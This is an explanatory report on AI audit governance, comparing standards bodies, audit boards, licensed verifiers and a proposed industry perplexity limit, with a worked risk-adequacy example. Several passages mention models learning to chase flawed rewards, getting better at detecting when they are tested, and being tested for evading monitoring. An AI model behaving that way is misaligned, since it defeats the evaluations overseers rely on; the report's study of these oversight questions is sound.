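Auditors who use the main international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, still rely on criteria the company sets for itself. The standard, published in 2023, requires a company to have an AI policy, assess its risks, choose controls and keep improving, but the company sets its own objectives and decides which risks it will accept. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including what their auditors need to know. It should make certificates more consistent, but it doesn't set a limit on risk either.

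The European Union gives some standards legal force. If European standards bodies write a standard at the Commission's request and the Commission accepts it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The request was mainly for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not on the severe risks that safety frameworks cover.

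Private bodies can revise their standards faster. One is AIUC, whose AIUC-1 standard is part of the joint offering with the AICPA that Desai welcomed. Desai also wants assurance to remain affordable for smaller companies, with expectations that match the risks. That is sensible for a company that sells a customer service agent. But a standard for frontier developers would have to include expensive tests, and a committee writing one standard for both groups would face pressure to leave them out.

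Standards committees depend on volunteers whose employers pay for their time, and the largest developers can afford to send the most people. A developer would gain more from a weak standard than from a weak framework of its own, because auditors may presume that criteria from a recognised expert body are suitable.

### An audit standards board

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that publishing more and more separate audit standards could do harm, because they would be inconsistent and soon out of date. It proposes a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body, a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on the board's standards, to give them legitimacy, but the board could work at the pace of the private sector.

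In company accounting, the PCAOB regulates how American auditors work, while another body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that companies follow. An AI board with only the PCAOB's powers could demand larger samples, better access and stricter independence, but the auditors it regulated would still have to report that the hypothetical developer tested six of its six models if the developer's definition of "model" excluded updates. The board would also need the power to define such terms for every developer, and perhaps to set some of the thresholds.

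Government approval would make it harder for the industry to take over the board. It would also slow the board down, and a government that wanted weak standards could refuse to approve strong ones.

### Licensed verification organisations

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, propose that governments and private regulators set the criteria instead of AI companies. They outlined the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each AI company hires one. The private regulator turns the government's outcomes into technical requirements and checks whether the company meets them. It loses its licence if its approach doesn't achieve the outcomes.

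The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version with "independent verification organisations". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the main attraction is that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities. Companies would choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain more legal certainty. Scholl describes this benefit as partial protection from certain kinds of liability. Scholl also points out that the only meaningful penalty Fathom's verifiers could impose is dropping the client, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators could impose lesser ones.

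*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that the government has enough power to require every company that wants to deploy advanced AI to work with a regulator. Without that power, participation is voluntary, and a developer that expects to fail can stay out. The paper also leaves open whether the regulators would be start-ups founded by people from AI companies or branches of existing firms. The founders of such start-ups would understand the models well, but they would be checking their former colleagues' work.

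Scholl's main objection is based on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the packages. If an employee of one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this. The penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while an agency that refused to give undeserved grades would have lost business at once. Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave the same way, offering the minimum the government allows as cheaply and quickly as possible.

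Hadfield and Clark's design partly answers Scholl's objection. Private regulators are not supposed to compete on the quality of their oversight, since each must achieve outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. In one of their examples, the government sets a threshold for consumers' access to bank credit, which officials could check every year by counting loans. They could not check the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because a lenient verifier and a strict one might both go ten years without a disaster. So the answer works for outcomes that show up quickly and often, but Scholl's objection still holds for the rare disasters that safety frameworks are mostly about.

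The government could look for quicker signs of a verifier's quality, for example by hiding known faults in a test model and counting how many each verifier finds. This would catch careless verifiers, but the government would still have to set a demanding standard for them to apply.

Another remedy is to assign verifiers at random, so that developers can't choose their own. Scholl notes that people discussed random assignment as part of the solution for the rating agencies, but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. That seems too strong, because verifiers would still compete if the government gave more assignments to those that found more of the hidden faults. They would be competing for the government's approval instead of the developers'. The scheme would have to be compulsory, since a developer assigned a strict verifier could otherwise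 leave.

### The auditor

Auditors can revise criteria faster than any committee, because they can add a question between audits or even during one. METR did so when its own checklist led Anthropic to discover that training might have affected what a model wrote in its reasoning.

Auditors are less suited to setting limits. Two equally competent auditors might tolerate very different levels of risk, and the developer could hire the more tolerant one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and recommends looking for ways to pay auditors that depend less on the client. Even with both reforms, auditors would lack the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. They can reasonably choose how to test a safeguard, since that is a technical question, but how often it may fail is partly a political question.

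### Industry agreement and the perplexity proposal

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to meet regularly and establish standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, OpenAI published the first detailed candidate for a shared measure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the idea to the accord in a comment that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

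The metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave each token that actually came next and averages −ln *p* over the whole text. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

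*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 at that point. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

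Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not exceed a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

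Perplexity does well on reliability, one of the five characteristics of suitable criteria. Two auditors who gave the same model the same text would get the same number, whereas they might disagree about whether a safety case is "strong". Perplexity's weaknesses are in relevance and completeness, and Pachocki acknowledged several of them. For example, it doesn't measure any task that people care about, and it misses improvements that companies make after the first stage of training.

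Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's curve, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much that leaves out.

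| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, so Anthropic was judging OpenAI's measure against one that it calculates itself.

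Kaplan also warned that developers could easily manipulate perplexity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report in Chinese. The warning rests on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target. Under a limit of this kind, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company that trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite.

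An auditor would notice a missing letter, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at once. Either change could raise the measured perplexity and still have an honest technical purpose. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would require competent auditors who read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

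Kaplan worries that a limit would also lead companies to rely on smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, in which flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as base models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the improvement may be smaller than it looks because models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

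Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because they think AI development needs to slow down and developers could improve a flawed standard over time. They think companies could be compared if a third party built one test dataset for everyone, replacing the separate ones companies use now. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figures cover 13 models and come from text in its own codebase. Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit or reached the milestone that lifts it.

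Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies and could check figures that nobody else can see. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all the measures at once, but the measures could disagree, so the companies would have to decide in advance what happens if a model exceeds one limit but not the others.

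Industry agreement has the advantage of speed. The two companies exchanged data and objections within about two weeks, whereas a standards committee on a three-year cycle would publish its limit long after the models had passed it. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop of 0.06, roughly the distance from 0.76 to 0.70, would have taken almost three years at the old rate and takes less than five months at the new one. But the companies that can move fastest all gain from a generous limit, or from one that restricts a rival more than themselves. They are a good source of proposed measures, but an outside body should choose the dataset, set the limit and decide who has crossed it.

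### How an adequacy review works

An adequacy reviewer has to work out how much risk would remain if the developer kept every promise in its framework. The reviewer lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and, for each one, estimates how much help the model gives, how often the safeguards fail, and whether the developer would notice a problem in time to act. The reviewer also compares the framework with good practice elsewhere and looks for risks it leaves out. Experts can try to break the safeguards, or the reviewer can give staff an invented test result to see whether their procedure would stop a release.

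The reviewer then compares the remaining risk with a limit. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 get through. If 1 in 10,000 of those goes on to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the risk is 1 in 200 a year. The framework is adequate if the limit is 1 in 100, but the risk is 50 times too high if the limit is 1 in 10,000.

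The numbers are invented, and a real estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, putting the risk anywhere between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2,000. If the limit were 1 in 100, the reviewer could not say whether the framework was adequate. If it were 1 in 10,000, the framework would fail even at 1 in 2,000. A reviewer can therefore sometimes reach a verdict when the science is uncertain, but not when no limit has been set.

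Someone outside the company has to set the limit because the developer earns the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. If the developer in the example chose a limit of 1 in 100 after seeing the estimate of 1 in 200, the reviewer would only be confirming that the risk was one the developer had already decided to accept. Other industries have outside limits, such as the one from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that a member of the public should have to bear from an industrial activity. A limit for AI would have to cover catastrophes that kill many people at once, and the acceptable chance of those would presumably be much lower.

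NYU Stern notes that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, and treats this as a reason for Illinois to have started with a compliance audit. That is a fair defence of a first law. Despite this disagreement, a reviewer could still publish an estimate with its range and assumptions, and a regulator could later compare the estimate with a limit.

### Combining outside and self-set criteria

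Most of the problems above come from letting one party set all the criteria. A government could instead set a legal minimum and let developers add stricter commitments. Developers would still design the safeguards, but the minimum would cover the questions on which they have the strongest incentive to promise little, such as how much risk is acceptable and which models need tests.

The penalties should not discourage developers from promising more than the legal minimum. Suppose the law requires 20 hours of expert testing for each new model, and a developer promises 40 hours but completes only 30. It has exceeded the legal minimum but broken its own framework. If the fine is the same for both kinds of breach, the developer's lawyers will advise it to promise 20 next time. A better rule would fine developers that fall below 20 hours. A developer that met the minimum but missed its own higher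 promise would have to publish and explain the shortfall, and would be fined only if it hid it. This would weaken the penalty for breaking extra promises, which is a real drawback, but developers would have less reason to delete them.

The auditor can contribute to the combination without writing the criteria. Under the New York bill, a verifier would report where a framework is too unclear to check, and Britain's offshore verifiers can record a reservation about the operator's choices. An AI auditor could do both. In the testing example, the auditor would confirm the 30 hours, report that the framework doesn't define "expert", and record an opinion that 40 hours is too few for a model with strong skills in biology. A regulator that received similar reservations about several developers would have good reason to raise the minimum.

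How much detail to require is a separate decision. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also expect the state to need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and a detailed framework is of little use unless someone is qualified to check it. A regulator could reasonably demand full detail about who acts, by what deadline, what record they keep and what counts as a deviation, since none of that depends on new science. Test methods change too quickly for that, so the regulator could instead require the developer to name its current method, justify it and publish any replacement before using it. The auditor would then always know which method applied on the day of a release.
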